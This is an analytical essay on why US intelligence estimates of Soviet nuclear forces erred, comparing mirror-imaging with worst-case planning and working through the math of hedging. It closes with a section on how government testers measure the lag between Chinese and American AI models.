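Team B thought mirror-imaging began with the way the United States collected intelligence. Satellites and listening posts supplied facts about weapons, so analysts wrote far more about each Soviet missile than about why the Soviet Union wanted it. According to the report that the CIA released, the analysts relied on their own values to explain Soviet motives.

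The panel traced those values to three American traditions. Americans saw peace as normal and war as an aberration because of their commercial tradition, and social equality as natural because of their democratic one. The third tradition was insular, because no enemy could threaten American territory with nuclear attack until the Soviet Union deployed its first ICBMs. Team B argued that these traditions led analysts to impose American distinctions on Soviet thinking, such as those between offense and defense, or between deterring a war and being able to fight one.

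Team B also complained that the NIEs assessed each weapon separately, which hid the cumulative effect from readers, and judged how Soviet forces would fare against American ones without showing the analysis. It accused some drafters of playing down the buildup because they knew what it meant for détente and arms control. Its main example was missile defense. In 1967 the agencies wrote that competing demands for money would constrain the Soviet program. In 1968 they said less about this, and by 1971 they had dropped it. Team B thought these changes followed the American debate over missile defense and called this a strong circumstantial case of political influence. The case is weaker than Team B claimed, because the two governments began negotiating limits on missile defenses in those years, which gave analysts an ordinary reason to write less about cost.

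### The staff review of February 1977

On 14 February 1977, the staff that helped the Director of Central Intelligence oversee the intelligence agencies circulated a draft assessment of these charges, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (CIA, 1977). The reviewers had examined the estimates of Soviet forces since 1960.

| Team B's charge | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| Analysts neglected soft data | True of the late 1960s. Work resumed in the 1970s, but the agencies had lost skilled people and files |
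| Mirror-imaging | Upheld for missile forces, and partly for civil defense and the effect of cost. Rejected for antisubmarine warfare and directed energy |
| Analysts studied weapons one at a time | Valid, partly because officials wanted separate estimates and few asked for one on Soviet policy |
| Comparisons with US forces lacked support | True of about half of those in several recent estimates |
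| Drafters slanted estimates to suit policy | Rejected |

The reviewers thought Team B was "close to the mark" in arguing that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. But they found Team B's own view of those motives "asserted, not documented," and they called the charge that the agencies had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic."

The reviewers' best example of mirror-imaging came from Soviet military history. The Soviet missile force had developed as an extension of the artillery. The reviewers argued that analysts who had studied that tradition would have been readier to expect Soviet leaders to want a preponderance of missiles.

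A weakness of the draft is that it gives two explanations for the low missile forecasts of the late 1960s without establishing how much each may have contributed. When the reviewers discuss mirror-imaging, they blame the belief that Soviet leaders would settle for rough parity. When they reject the charge of policy bias, they credit the analysts with weighing the length of current construction programs, the age of the missiles, research under way and competing demands. The reviewers also understate the error, since until 1968 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to stop short of parity.

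Four days later, a senior official on the same staff replied in a memorandum filed under the same title, CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977). This official had written most of the Air Force footnotes that Team B praised. The official would have signed Team B's report, but conceded that it was not as well documented as it should have been, perhaps because the panel had so little time.

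### What each diagnosis predicts

Worst-casing pushes errors in one direction. Analysts who assume the worst when unsure will overestimate any weapon that could hurt them, most of all where the evidence is thinnest.

Analysts who mirror-image, assuming that the Soviet Union shared American priorities, will overestimate its numbers of the weapons the United States relied on and underestimate its numbers of those the United States did without. Both diagnoses therefore predict overestimates of heavy bombers, which the United States valued and also feared. They differ over weapons that the Soviet Union needed much more than the United States did, which mirror-imaging would lead analysts to underestimate and worst-casing to overestimate.

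Critics who blame an error on mirror-imaging also need to name the American belief or practice that analysts projected, because otherwise almost any error can be called mirror-imaging afterward. In the mid-1960s, for example, American theories of deterrence called for far fewer missiles than the United States was building. Projecting those theories onto the Soviet Union gave a forecast that was much too low, and analysts would have done better to project what the United States was actually doing.

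### The forces aimed at Europe and Asia

The Soviet Union faced enemies much closer to home than the United States did. American bombers and missiles were based near Soviet borders, Britain and France had their own nuclear weapons, and relations with China deteriorated from the late 1950s. Soviet planners therefore had good reason to want a large force of medium-range weapons, and US analysts repeatedly underestimated how large it would be.

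From 1954 to early 1957, Garthoff reports, the agencies expected the number of Soviet jet medium bombers to level off at about 700 by 1958. By 1960 the Soviet Union had more than 1,400. This error was connected to the bomber gap, because the May 1955 estimate divided a fixed force of 1,400 evenly between medium and heavy bombers. The Soviet Union ended up with only about 200 heavy bombers and tankers. The estimated total was too low by a few hundred, but the estimated share of heavy aircraft was half, when the real share was about an eighth. The comparison is rough, because the later count may include naval bombers that the 1955 table left out. It still suggests that the main mistake was about Soviet priorities, since analysts who were only exaggerating the danger would have had no reason to keep the number of medium bombers low.

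The forecasts of medium- and intermediate-range missiles were also too low, and the agencies kept raising them as they found more launch sites.

| Estimate | Launchers expected | Date |
|---|---|---|
| February and December 1960 | 250 | Mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 275–300 | 1965–66 |
| September 1961 | 350–450 | 1962–63 |
| July 1962 | 550–650 | 1965 |
| March 1963 | 700–750 | Mid-1964 |
| Outcome | 709 | |

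The June 1961 estimate was too high for Soviet ICBMs and too low for medium-range missiles. The drafters thought the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers when it had four, and they expected its medium-range force to stop at 300 launchers or fewer, less than half of what it became. General caution cannot explain both mistakes. The drafters may have assumed that Soviet leaders cared most about being able to strike the United States, which would explain both.

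Garthoff counts these underestimates as mirror-imaging because American planners gave priority to intercontinental war and called everything else "peripheral," a word that made little sense for a government with NATO forces near its borders. In 1963 the estimators admitted to having "difficulty understanding the Soviet rationale" for so many medium-range weapons and suggested that Soviet strategic thinking had lagged behind. Garthoff sees the same error in the forecasts of a huge Soviet tanker fleet, since estimators assumed that Soviet planners would want to give their bombers intercontinental range. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) argues that estimators made this mistake about the heavy bombers too, presuming that the Soviet Union would follow the American lead although it had little experience of long-range bombing.

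Garthoff is unfair to Team B when he adds that critics of mirror-imaging have not recognized this example of it. Team B called the separation of peripheral from intercontinental forces "unabashed mirror-imaging," and pointed out that the agencies had justified it in 1969 by noting that the Pentagon planned American forces the same way. It also found that in 1964 the agencies had expected the Soviet long-range air force's medium bombers and tankers to fall from almost 900 to between 290 and 510 by 1970. There were still 650 in mid-1976. Steven Rosen, a Harvard political scientist who defends the Team B exercise, agrees with Garthoff that analysts overestimated the intercontinental forces and underestimated the medium-range ones because they assumed that Soviet leaders cared most about striking the United States.

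Team B used mirror-imaging only to argue that the threat was larger than estimated in the NIEs. It did not consider that mirror-imaging might also have exaggerated the threat to the United States. It made a similar mistake when it compared the Backfire with the American FB-111, projecting the American reliance on aerial refueling onto Soviet planners.

Air defenses are another case where mirror-imaging made a threat look larger. US analysts measured Soviet air defenses mainly against the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, found them inadequate and could not see why the Soviet Union kept spending so much on them. But Soviet planners also had to worry about the other American, NATO and Asian air forces around their borders. Some US estimators, especially in the Air Force and the Defense Department, wrongly concluded that the SA-5 antiaircraft missile must be meant to shoot down missiles,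 because its ability to reach high altitudes made little sense given how the United States planned to attack with its bombers.

American priorities may not fully explain the low missile forecasts, because British analysts also estimated the medium-range missiles poorly, even though those missiles could reach Britain.

### The diagnoses case by case

| Estimates | Error | Mirror-imaging | Worst-casing |
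|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers and tankers, 1955–57 | Too high | Fits | Fits |
| Aircraft carriers, 1954–56 | Too high | Fits, since the US Navy relied on them | Fits |
| Medium bombers and missiles, 1954–61 | Too low | Fits | Does not fit |
| ICBMs, 1957–61 | Too high | Explains the priority but not the numbers | Fits |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Judged unlikely | Possible | Does not fit |
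| ICBMs, 1963–68 | Too low | Fits if analysts copied American theory | Does not fit |
| Civil defense, before 1976 | Program larger than believed | Fits | Does not fit |
| Backfire's role, Air Force view | Too high | Fits | Fits |
| ICBM accuracy, late 1970s | Too high | No clear prediction | Fits |
| Modernization, 1974–86 | Too high | No clear prediction | Fits in part |
| Gorbachev's military policy, 1987–88 | Change missed | No clear prediction | Fits in part |

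Worst-casing explains the size of the missile gap better than mirror-imaging does. Analysts who copied American plans would have forecast a Soviet ICBM force about as large as the American one. The agencies forecast a force that would grow much faster and become much larger. Garthoff attributes this to poor information combined with assumptions that leaned toward the worst case, which analysts considered more prudent.

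Another cause of the overestimates of modernization was that analysts forecast each weapon separately, which can make the total much too high even if no one exaggerates any part of it. By 1982 CIA analysts had noticed that the forecast for each new weapon might be reasonable, but that the Soviet Union could not afford all of them together, even at the "low" forecasts, without an unlikely jump in spending. Suppose, with invented figures, that five new missiles each have a 70 percent chance of arriving on time. An analyst who considers them one by one will forecast all five, but on average only 3.5 will arrive on time. If the programs are independent, the chance that all five will is 17 percent.

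The analysts could not tell which programs the Soviet Union would cut. By 1986 they had a method that ran thousands of random simulations for each weapon and produced a more likely total. The head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote explaining the problem in that year's NIE, but the estimate went out without it. Team B had complained that studying weapons one at a time hid the size of the threat, but by the 1980s this practice was making the threat look too large.

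The estimates of Mikhail Gorbachev's policy are harder to classify. In November 1987 the agencies judged that even the most radical Soviet reformers would not accept an inferior military position or give up competing with the West. On 1 December 1988 they thought it "prudent to adopt a wait-and-see attitude" toward signs of change in how the Soviet Union planned to fight. Less than a week later Gorbachev announced his unilateral troop cuts, including the withdrawal of six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. The appeal to prudence sounds like worst-casing, but the agencies were also slow to give up a picture of Soviet aims that had been roughly right for decades, and people do that without any wish to exaggerate. CIA analysts working outside the NIE process did better. In June 1988 they saw "a good chance" of unilateral Soviet cuts by the end of the decade.

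### Thin evidence, service interests and political pressure

Poor evidence, the simplest rival explanation, accounts for the size of the errors of the 1950s but not their direction, since ignorance alone should produce about as many high forecasts as low ones for each kind of weapon. Garthoff judges that missing information was not the main problem in the estimates of medium-range forces. The ICBM forecasts of the 1960s were also too low despite good counts.

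Service interests explain more, particularly why some agencies' estimates were further off than others. The Air Force gave the highest figures for Soviet bombers and ICBMs, the weapons that justified its own. In the mid-1950s the agencies also forecast too many Soviet submarines, aircraft carriers and all-weather fighters, and Garthoff traces most of the errors in those years to the military services. The services' interests might even explain some of the neglect of Soviet medium-range weapons, which did little to support the case for American intercontinental forces.

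But all the agencies accepted most of these figures, including the CIA, which had no weapons to buy. The Air Force also accepted the low ICBM forecast of 1967, against its own interest. Some members of Team B instead blamed civilian analysts for toning down military warnings out of bureaucratic rivalry. Garthoff replies that if they did so, it was to their credit. Lawrence Freedman, in his history of the estimates, considers both how the agencies were organized and what their analysts assumed. That is sensible, because an officer who has spent a career preparing to fight Soviet bombers may sincerely expect many of them.

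Whether political pressure explains the errors depends on the kind of pressure. Richard Betts, a political scientist at Columbia University, distinguishes deliberately changing a conclusion to please policymakers, which he thinks was rare, from unconscious bias caused by an analyst's own political assumptions. Direct pressure occurred in a few cases, such as Melvin Laird's intervention in 1969. In April 1950 the CIA judged that even 200 atomic bombs would not necessarily lead Soviet leaders to attack. The State Department and all the military intelligence offices dissented, and two months later the CIA abandoned the judgment under pressure.

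The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* treats the missile gap as an example of how election politics can distort threat assessments. That explanation describes the public debate well, but not the National Intelligence Estimates. The agencies made their highest ICBM forecasts from 1957 to 1960, under a president who doubted the gap and wanted to hold down military spending. If they had been trying to please him, they would have forecast fewer missiles.

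In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that people who disagreed about whether threats deter a rival or provoke it mostly disagreed about what the Soviet Union wanted. The two camps in the argument over the NIEs were also mostly divided over Soviet intentions. Critics who were sure that Soviet leaders sought victory could blame any reassuring estimate on mirror-imaging, while those who were sure that they sought security could blame any alarming one on worst-casing. Jervis also observed that governments tend to see a rival's behavior as more centralized and planned than it is. Analysts who made that mistake would have taken weapons that Soviet factories pushed on the armed forces as evidence of a deliberate plan, and so overestimated the threat without either hedging or mirror-imaging.

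### Telling them apart before the outcome is known

An analyst can look for both errors in a draft by listing its assumptions and asking where each one came from. Betts thinks the most useful function of the NIE process was to make people separate what they had observed, deduced and assumed. The official who replied to the 1977 staff review wanted a new study of Soviet strategy organized in much the same way. An assumption that came from American practice, with no evidence that the rival shares it, points to mirror-imaging. If the drafters chose a value because it was safer to plan on, the problem is worst-casing.

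The analyst then changes the assumptions and recalculates. To check for worst-casing, the analyst replaces every cautious value with the most likely one and compares the total with what the rival can afford. To check for mirror-imaging, the analyst takes the rival's position and lists who could attack it, from where and with what. For the Soviet Union in 1955, that list would have begun with the American bases around its borders, and an analyst would have had trouble explaining why half the Soviet bomber force should be heavy aircraft.

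Puzzlement is also a warning that an assumption may be wrong. The estimators of 1963 could not understand why the Soviet Union had built so many medium-range missiles. They concluded that Soviet thinking was behind the times, when they should have suspected their own assumption about what the missiles were for.

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles that Heuer wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986 on how people judge incomplete and ambiguous evidence. In his best-known method, the analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists the possible explanations side by side and looks for evidence inconsistent with each.

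Analysts could have used this method in the summer of 1958 to compare the view that the Soviet Union's first priority was reaching the United States with the view that it was nearby enemies. The first Sputniks and the ICBM tests fitted either view, since a country concerned mainly with its neighbors might still develop an ICBM. But the Soviet Union had fired only six ICBMs, compared with hundreds of shorter-range missiles. Short-range missiles are easier to develop, so the test firings alone would not have shown which view was right. However, the Office of National Estimates had also noticed in May 1957 that the Soviet Union was building fewer heavy bombers and more medium ones than expected. Together, the missile and bomber figures gave analysts a reason to raise their forecasts of medium-range forces and lower those of intercontinental ones three years before the satellite photographs did.

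## Deciding when to plan for the worst

Even if an analyst removes every cautious assumption from an estimate, the planner still faces a hard choice. If the United States prepared only for a middle estimate of the Soviet force, it would be underprepared about half the time.

The case for preparing for a larger Soviet force than seems likely starts from the estimators' own argument that an underestimate might mean defeat, while an overestimate would only waste money. Too small a force might also tempt an enemy to start a war. Because missiles take years to build, a government that discovers a shortfall during a crisis cannot correct it in time. In *Mutual Deterrence*, a speech he gave as Secretary of Defense, McNamara (1967) argued that security depends on "assuming a worst plausible case." He wanted American forces that could absorb the full weight of a Soviet attack and still destroy the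 Soviet Union as a society.

The forecasts of the 1960s support him. In 1970 the Soviet Union had almost twice as many ICBM launchers as the high end of the 1964 forecast, so planners needed some margin.

A hedge can also be right even if the danger never arrives. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* describes how scientists urged the United States to build an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would get one first. By June 1942, Germany had decided against an all-out effort. According to the article, the scientists were still right to push for the bomb, given how little they knew, although the project cost 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944.

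### How much insurance to buy

Suppose the United States needs one protected missile of its own for every Soviet launcher, and that each missile it is short, or has to spare, costs the same as the last. The best level to plan for is then the percentile given by:

cost of shortfall ÷ (cost of shortfall + cost of excess)

If being one missile short is nine times as bad as having one too many, the right force size to plan for is the 90th percentile (9 ÷ 10), which the analyst thinks the Soviet Union has only a 10 percent chance of exceeding. At that point, one more missile has a 10 percent chance of preventing a loss of 9 and a 90 percent chance of causing a loss of 1. The expected benefit and the expected loss are both 0.9, so there is nothing to gain by buying it.

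The table applies the rule to an invented estimate with a median of 200 Soviet launchers and a 10 percent chance of more than 400. The estimate has a lognormal distribution, which means the logarithm of the number of launchers follows a bell curve.

| Cost of one missile short, if one too many costs 1 | Percentile to plan for | Launchers to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 200 |
| 3 | 75th | About 290 |
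| 9 | 90th | 400 |
| 19 | 95th | About 490 |
| 99 | 99th | About 700 |

Every row uses the same estimate but a different judgment of how bad it would be to prepare for too few launchers or too many. A planner can therefore prepare for 700 launchers while agreeing that 200 is the middle estimate.

The harm from a missile shortfall does not really grow in proportion to its size. A country might lose nothing by being 10 missiles short and everything by being 300 short, so its planners would have to compare whole outcomes. If they treat defeat as infinitely bad, the formula gives the 100th percentile and no force is large enough. McNamara's word "plausible" avoids this result but does not specify where to stop.

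The danger of a shortfall also depends on how soon planners would notice it. By 1963 satellites were photographing Soviet silos that took about two years to build, which gave the United States some time to respond. In 1957 it had no such warning, so a larger margin made more sense.

### Adding caution more than once

In the same speech, McNamara said that planners had to be conservative "in all our estimates" of an aggressor's capabilities and intentions. This advice is risky because it applies caution in the estimates rather than in the decision, and cautious assumptions compound, as the generous ones about the Backfire's range did.

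Suppose an analyst forecasts missile production by multiplying four uncertain numbers: factories, production lines per factory, monthly output per line and months of production. The four are independent and lognormal, with equal spread. To be safe, the analyst sets each at its 90th percentile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the median on a logarithmic scale. Logarithms add when numbers are multiplied, so the forecast is 4 × 1.28 = 5.12 of these standard deviations above the median. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard deviation of the total is only √4 = 2 times that of a single factor. The forecast is therefore 5.12 / 2 = 2.56 standard deviations above the median, at about the 99.5th percentile, which leaves about a 1 in 200 chance of a larger force instead of the 1 in 10 the analyst intended.

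If the 90th percentile of each of the four numbers is 1.5 times its median, multiplying those percentiles gives a forecast about five times the median of the product. The true 90th percentile of the product is only 2.25 times its median. The overstatement is smaller when the four numbers rise and fall together, as they might if Soviet leaders gave missiles high priority, and it disappears if they are perfectly correlated.

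Caution can also build up as a figure passes from one office to the next. In a conversation on 5 December 1962, excerpted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), McNamara told President Kennedy that the estimates of how many nuclear weapons the United States needed were very uncertain, and advised him to "take that requirement and double it and buy it." Kennedy could question this because he could see what McNamara had added. In the invented example, an analyst might hand over a best estimate of 400 launchers and a planner might double it to 800, without either of them knowing that this is again the 99.5th percentile.

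Kennedy did have doubts. In the National Security Archive's *Meeting on the Defense Budget* (1962), a transcript from the same day, he says, "I don't see quite why we're building as many as we're building."

### What the extra weapons cost

By 1962 Boeing had built 744 B-52s, about five times the number of heavy bombers the Soviet Union ever had in service. Fear of a bomber gap cannot explain all of them, since the Air Force would have wanted a large fleet anyway.

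The missile gap does not fully explain the American missile force either. In WGBH's *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalls that within a month of taking office in 1961 he had concluded that the gap was in America's favor. The new administration's budget review still proposed adding $1,088 million for strategic forces and air defense in fiscal 1962, according to the part published in the Office of the Historian's *The task of thinking through the implications of national security objectives*. In September the intelligence agencies stopped claiming that the Soviets were ahead. Two months later, *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy* reported that the government already had 600 Minuteman missiles on order. The Air Force wanted 600 more in the next budget, and McNamara proposed 100.

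By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. It had ordered about 400 of the Minuteman missiles after its own analysts had stopped believing in a Soviet lead. McNamara said in a 1967 speech that the forces on alert had more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them, if they reached the Soviet Union, would kill over a third of its people and destroy half its industry. Some of the extra weapons were sensible insurance against losses in a Soviet attack. But a hostile essay in The New York Review of Books charged that McNamara had wasted billions of dollars by giving in to Kennedy on the missile gap, and that he admitted the waste himself.

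The money had other uses. Kennedy wanted to spend generously on transport aircraft, ships and helicopters because he thought the United States was much more likely to fight with conventional forces than with nuclear ones.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that the American rush for ICBMs also reduced safety, by bringing forward the time when a president would have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. That may be right, although both countries were developing ICBMs before anyone spoke of a missile gap.

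A larger American force also looked more dangerous from Moscow. The American Prospect's *U.S. Military Plan Nuclear First Strike 1963* (1994) reports that from 1957 the US military prepared plans for a preemptive nuclear strike that relied on its growing lead in land-based missiles. Military and intelligence leaders presented an assessment of these plans to Kennedy in July 1961, the summer when analysts had once expected the United States to be in most danger. Some Air Force and CIA leaders apparently thought the American lead might be large enough for a successful first strike in late 1963. Such plans did not prove that the United States intended to attack, but Soviet planners could hardly count on that difference, and American analysts did not when they judged Soviet plans.

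### Whether each side was arming against the other

Many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, a problem Jervis (1978) examined in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) explains how this can happen without ill will. No state can be sure that another will stay peaceful, so each one arms. This enables it to threaten the others, which arm in turn and start to regard it as hostile. As a result, two governments that would both be content with safety can end up less safe.

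McNamara came to believe that worst-case planning was driving the arms race. In September 1967 he said that each side's nuclear programs, and even programs it might realistically start, "necessarily trigger reactions on the other side."

There is good evidence that each side reacted to some extent to the other's forces. The Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba partly because it was behind, and it began its large ICBM buildup after the United States had ordered most of its own force. Podvig argues that alarm over new Soviet missiles in the late 1970s helped drive an American buildup. The Soviet intelligence alert that began in 1981 lasted through much of the decade, and Garthoff dates its peak to late 1983, during the American buildup. Jervis finds that after the mid-1960s leaders on both sides competed because of "nightmares of inferiority" and did not expect superiority to bring them political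 gains.

But the word "necessarily" is too strong. The United States stopped at 1,054 ICBM launchers, while the Soviet Union passed that number in 1969 and kept going to about 1,600. Harold Brown, Carter's Secretary of Defense, concluded that the Soviets built up whether the United States did or not. His remark fits the launcher counts, but the United States was putting more warheads on its missiles during those years, so a Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen no pause in the American buildup.

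Albert Wohlstetter dismissed the idea of an action-reaction arms race as a "portentous tautology." He had a point, since rivals always pay some attention to each other. The theory is useful only if it predicts which programs will provoke a response, how large the response will be and how soon it will come. Soviet factories that pushed weapons on the armed forces would have kept producing them even with little American provocation.

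Jervis does not think that the Cold War as a whole was mainly a security dilemma. Soviet leaders expected communism to spread and wanted to help it along, and American leaders tried to reduce Soviet influence wherever they could. Better reassurance might have slowed the arms competition without ending the conflict. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that even in the arms control talks behind the START I treaty, each government used its own idea of strategic stability to advance its agenda.

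So the Soviet reaction was probably real but uneven, and planners can include it in the calculation. Suppose that every extra American missile, needed or not, leads the Soviet Union to take steps that cost the United States 2. The rule becomes:

(cost of shortfall − cost of reaction) ÷ (cost of shortfall + cost of excess)

With the earlier costs of 9 and 1, this gives 7 ÷ 10, so the planner should prepare for the 70th percentile (about 270 launchers) instead of the 90th (about 400).

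A hawk could put a negative number in the same place. If each extra missile discouraged the Soviet Union from competing, and that effect was worth 0.5 to the United States, the planner should prepare for the 95th percentile. People who disagree about how a rival will respond can therefore choose different plans from the same estimate of its forces.

A planner choosing between building 400 and 1,000 missiles needs a forecast of the Soviet force in each case. The National Intelligence Estimates gave little help with this, since they treated the Soviet threat as fixed. Garthoff attributes this partly to the estimators' belief that Soviet aims were mainly offensive.

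### A hedge kept apart from the forecast

McNamara had handled the problem better in late 1966 than he did in his speech. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* noted that the Soviet Union was deploying hardened ICBMs faster than the 1965 NIE had forecast. The NIE had given 200 to 250 SS-11 launchers for mid-1968, and the agencies now expected 320 to 400. But the faster pace was still within the "higher than expected" case on which McNamara had based American programs. Because he had kept that case separate from the forecast, he could see that the forecast was wrong but the programs had allowed for the error.

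He also expected that if the United States built a missile defense to protect its cities from a heavy Soviet attack, the Soviet Union would add enough missiles to overcome it, leaving Americans no safer.

His hedge against Soviet missile defenses was less successful. He thought the United States had to assume that the Soviet Union would have defenses around its major cities by the early 1970s. Partly to overcome them, he sped up development of the Poseidon submarine missile and planned a Minuteman with three separately aimed warheads. But the Soviet Union built defenses only around Moscow, and the 1972 treaty on missile defense ruled out a nationwide system. The United States kept adding warheads even though one of the original reasons had largely gone. By then it had other reasons, including the arrival of Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads.

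These cases suggest four rules for anyone who prepares or uses such an estimate:

1. **Report the distribution.** "Probably about 200, with a 10 percent chance of more than 400" lets planners with different views of the costs work from the same estimate. A single cautious figure does not.
2. **Label the hedge.** Senator Gary Hart, who thought worst cases should not be the mainstay of an NIE, wanted the Director of Central Intelligence to give two things. As he wrote in the report of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, these were a catalogue of what an adversary might do and the Director's own judgment of what it probably would do. He did not want a wish to raise defense spending, or to limit it, to influence that judgment.
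3. **Name who chose it.** The choice of percentile depends on how much danger and expense a country will accept, which is a decision for its political leaders. An analyst who makes it for them should at least sign it.
4. **Say what would lower it.** In the invented example, the planner might agree to cut the figure from 400 launchers to 290 if new photographs covered most of the likely sites and showed no construction. The time to agree on this is before factories, bases and budgets depend on the higher number.

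## Estimating a rival AI program

Like the Cold War estimators, American officials who judge Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) have to measure what exists, project what comes next and infer what it is for. But they have a large advantage, because anyone can download and test many of the best Chinese AI models, while nobody in Washington could test-fire a Soviet missile. These models are open-weight, which means their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights secret and sell access instead.

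| What officials want to know | How they can find out | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How good are the released models? | Test them | Whether the tests resemble real work |
| How much computing power does China have? | Count chips sold and data centers built | Smuggled chips, and what the buildings contain |
| What are companies and the state holding back? | Infer it from papers, job notices and leaks | Almost everything |
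| What do Chinese leaders want from AI? | Infer it from documents and spending | Whether the documents state real aims |

### How far behind Chinese models are

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese AI models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best models that American companies had released.

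CAISI treated the models like students taking an exam. It assumed that each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and that:

chance of solving a task = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

It found the model abilities and task difficulties that best fitted the results, then compared the trend for American models with the trend for Chinese ones. On its published scale, every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

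The lag was shorter in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. Epoch AI, a research organization that combines many tests into one index, calculated that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

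Other testers measured hacking ability alone. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Z.ai then released GLM-5.3, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared it with the closed models on Epoch's index.

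| Source | Models compared | Ability tested | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models | Broad | About 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | Broad | About 6 |
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023 | Broad | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Barry, 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Hacking | 6–7 |

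A Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, seemed to overturn these figures. It was released on 16 July 2026 and beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that users see. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, quoted in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a lag of six to eight months.

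A week later the British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They had given the model 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never took full control, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers ran only a few evaluations, but the differences were large. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in one kind of work and far behind in another, so a single figure for "the gap" would mislead anyone mainly concerned with hacking.

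### Why the figures differ

The choice of tasks matters most. By DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was only about two months behind. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test, so DeepSeek had not simply invented its numbers, but the two had mostly chosen different tests. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 percent on one set of mathematics problems. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Scores on easy tests bunch together near 100 percent, and developers may have trained their models on public questions. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's because CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw the results.

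Testers can also report different lags even when they agree on how two models compare. American companies release a new best model every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model usually scores between two American ones. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes three ways to calculate the lag. Suppose, with invented scores, that American models reach 100 in January and 110 in May, and a Chinese model reaches 105 in July. Counting from the January model gives a lag of six months, and counting from the May model gives two. A line drawn between the two American scores passes 105 in March, which gives four.

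Epoch AI's own figures support two different estimates of the lag. It compared open-weight and closed models since January 2026 and found that the open-weight models trailed by an average of four months and by 8 points on its index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. But it also estimates that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take seven months. CAISI had made nearly the same comparison in May, when it found V4 Pro comparable to GPT-5 and behind GPT-5.5, and it estimated the lag at eight months.

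A steady lag in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. At 6 points a year, the pace Epoch gives for models without the newer "reasoning" training, a seven-month lag equals 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, it equals more than 8.

Percentages are even harder to interpret. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) gives the gap as 2.7 percent, citing an April report from Stanford University. In June, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 percent, a "record low" according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the record low as about 3 percent. These figures cannot all come from one series. The zero point on many rating scales is also arbitrary. V4 Pro's rating of 800 is 37 percent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI had added 1,000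 points to every rating, the gap would be 20 percent with no change in either model.

All these figures use release dates, and companies hold their models back for different lengths of time. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives an example from early 2026, when public releases suggested a gap of under two months. But Anthropic reportedly already had its stronger Mythos model in February, while Moonshot probably released its model within weeks of finishing it. The commenter therefore estimated the true gap at about six months. The argument is sound, but outsiders can only guess how long each company waits.

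In November 2026 the chairmen of two congressional committees wrote in a joint report that the assumption of a six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, particularly hacking (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They cited an Anthropic study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The study compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier, and found that both could build complete attacks on their own.

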